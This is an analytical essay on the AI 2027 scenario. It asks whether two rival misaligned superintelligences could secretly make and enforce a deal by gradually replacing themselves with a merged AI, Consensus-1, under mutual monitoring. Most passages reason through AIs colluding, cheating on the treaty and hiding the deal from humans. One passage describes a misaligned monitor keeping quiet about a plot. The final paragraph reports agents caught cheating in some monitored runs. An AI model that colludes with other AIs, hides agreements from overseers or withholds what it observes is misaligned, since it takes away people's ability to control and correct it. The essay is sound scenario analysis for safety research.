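A promise between rival AIs wouldn't be enough, because no court could enforce it and whichever AI came out stronger could break it. In *AI 2027*, the two AIs build their agreement into a new AI, Consensus-1, which replaces them both. Anyone who knows how to make a superintelligence follow a company's rules can also make one follow a treaty. Nobody can do this today, but the AIs can by that stage of the story.

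Replacing the old AIs is dangerous because one side could keep its own while the other gave its up. So the two sides replace their systems gradually and monitor each other. If one side cheats after each has replaced 30%, it has to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own machines that already run the new AI. If each side started with a strength of 1, that is 0.7 against 1.3. Hiding a data centre to keep the old AI running isn't much safer for the cheat, because once most of a country's machines run the new AI, they will help to find it.

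The sides in the story aren't equal, which changes the result. Suppose Agent-5's side starts with 3 units of strength and DeepCent-2's with 1. With 30% replaced, Agent-5 still has 2.1 units, while DeepCent-2 and the new AI have 1.9 between them, so Agent-5 could cheat and win. In general, a side that is *a* times as strong as the other can win by cheating until it has replaced a fraction (1 − 1/*a*)/2 of its systems. This fraction is one third for a side three times as strong, and it never exceeds half.

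The two AIs could deal with this by having the stronger side replace its systems first. Agent-5 could safely replace a third of its systems before DeepCent-2 replaced any, because DeepCent-2 would still be too weak to attack. This argument treats strength as a simple sum, and it would fail if a small remnant with the right weapon could win a war. But it suggests that unequal strength doesn't rule out a gradual replacement.

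Gatlen accepts that the AIs might have good reasons to cooperate, but doubts that they could carry out the deal. The most serious problem is that Agent-5 understands Consensus-1 better than DeepCent-2 does. A gradual replacement lets DeepCent-2 count the machines running the new AI, but DeepCent-2 also has to know that AI's goals. If the new AI secretly favours Agent-5, each replacement weakens DeepCent-2. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer less for all of them, so owners of good cars may refuse to sell. Likewise, DeepCent-2 might demand so much extra, to cover the risk of a trick, that Agent-5 would refuse the deal.

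This objection is strong because the same problem defeats the human inspectors. DeepCent-2 is better placed than they are, since it helps design Consensus-1 and is itself superhuman. It could insist on a design simple enough for it to understand fully, even if that made Consensus-1 less capable. Whether Agent-5 would accept such a design depends on how much it fears a war.

Gatlen also thinks it would be very hard to merge two sets of values, which would be a problem if Consensus-1 had to do so. Gatlen gives a 90.1% chance that extracting and transplanting Agent-5's values accurately would take it more than a year.

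But the two AIs could keep their values separate and give Consensus-1 a rule for dividing resources between them, as their counterparts do in the slowdown ending. Agent-5's goal is also unusually simple, because it only has to keep the world safe for Agent-4.

Gatlen suggests a lottery as an alternative. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning, and a 10% chance of DeepCent-2 winning. They could instead agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that DeepCent-2 does, which would double each AI's chance of survival. But no stronger third party exists to make the loser accept deletion, so the lottery needs enforcement even more than the treaty does.

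### Would other AIs expose the deal?

The bargain is easier to imagine because *AI 2027* has only two AIs that matter. Gatlen, like Max Harms, doubts that one American company would get far ahead of the others. Gatlen adds that the largest companies have too much political influence for the government to push them aside. Scott Alexander answers that progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months turns into a huge gap in ability. At a rate of one year of progress per week, a two-month lead equals about nine years of progress.

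As Gatlen points out, if a small delay makes the other American companies irrelevant, it should do the same to DeepCent, a Chinese company that is two or three months behind. The best reply is probably that DeepCent-2 has the Chinese government's backing. It could get China to threaten or bomb American data centres, or try to convince the world that both AIs should be shut down. A weaker AI can therefore be worth bargaining with, but that also applies to a weaker American AI with allies in Congress.

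A deal between AIs would be harder to keep secret if more of them were involved. If each AI had an independent 5% chance of revealing it, two would keep the secret about 90% of the time, and ten only about 60%. An AI that expected a poor share might also do better by reporting the others and earning the humans' trust. In the slowdown ending, one honest participant is enough to break the secrecy, because Safer-4 tells the White House everything that DeepCent-2 proposes.

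An honest AI also has to understand what it sees, and Agent-2 can't when it monitors Agent-5. A misaligned AI might understand the plot but keep quiet, because reporting it would lead people to examine its own goals. And several misaligned AIs could make a larger deal, as they do in the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario.

The study by Chen and colleagues offers a little evidence on how AIs work together. Its agents shared findings and built on one another's code, so copies of a current model can cooperate on research when people ask them to. The agents and the reviewer that had to approve their code were all Claude Opus 4.8, and monitoring caught some form of cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. But the agents and their reviewer had no rival goals and nothing to divide between them. Cooperation would be much harder for Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, because each would have a strong reason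 to cheat.
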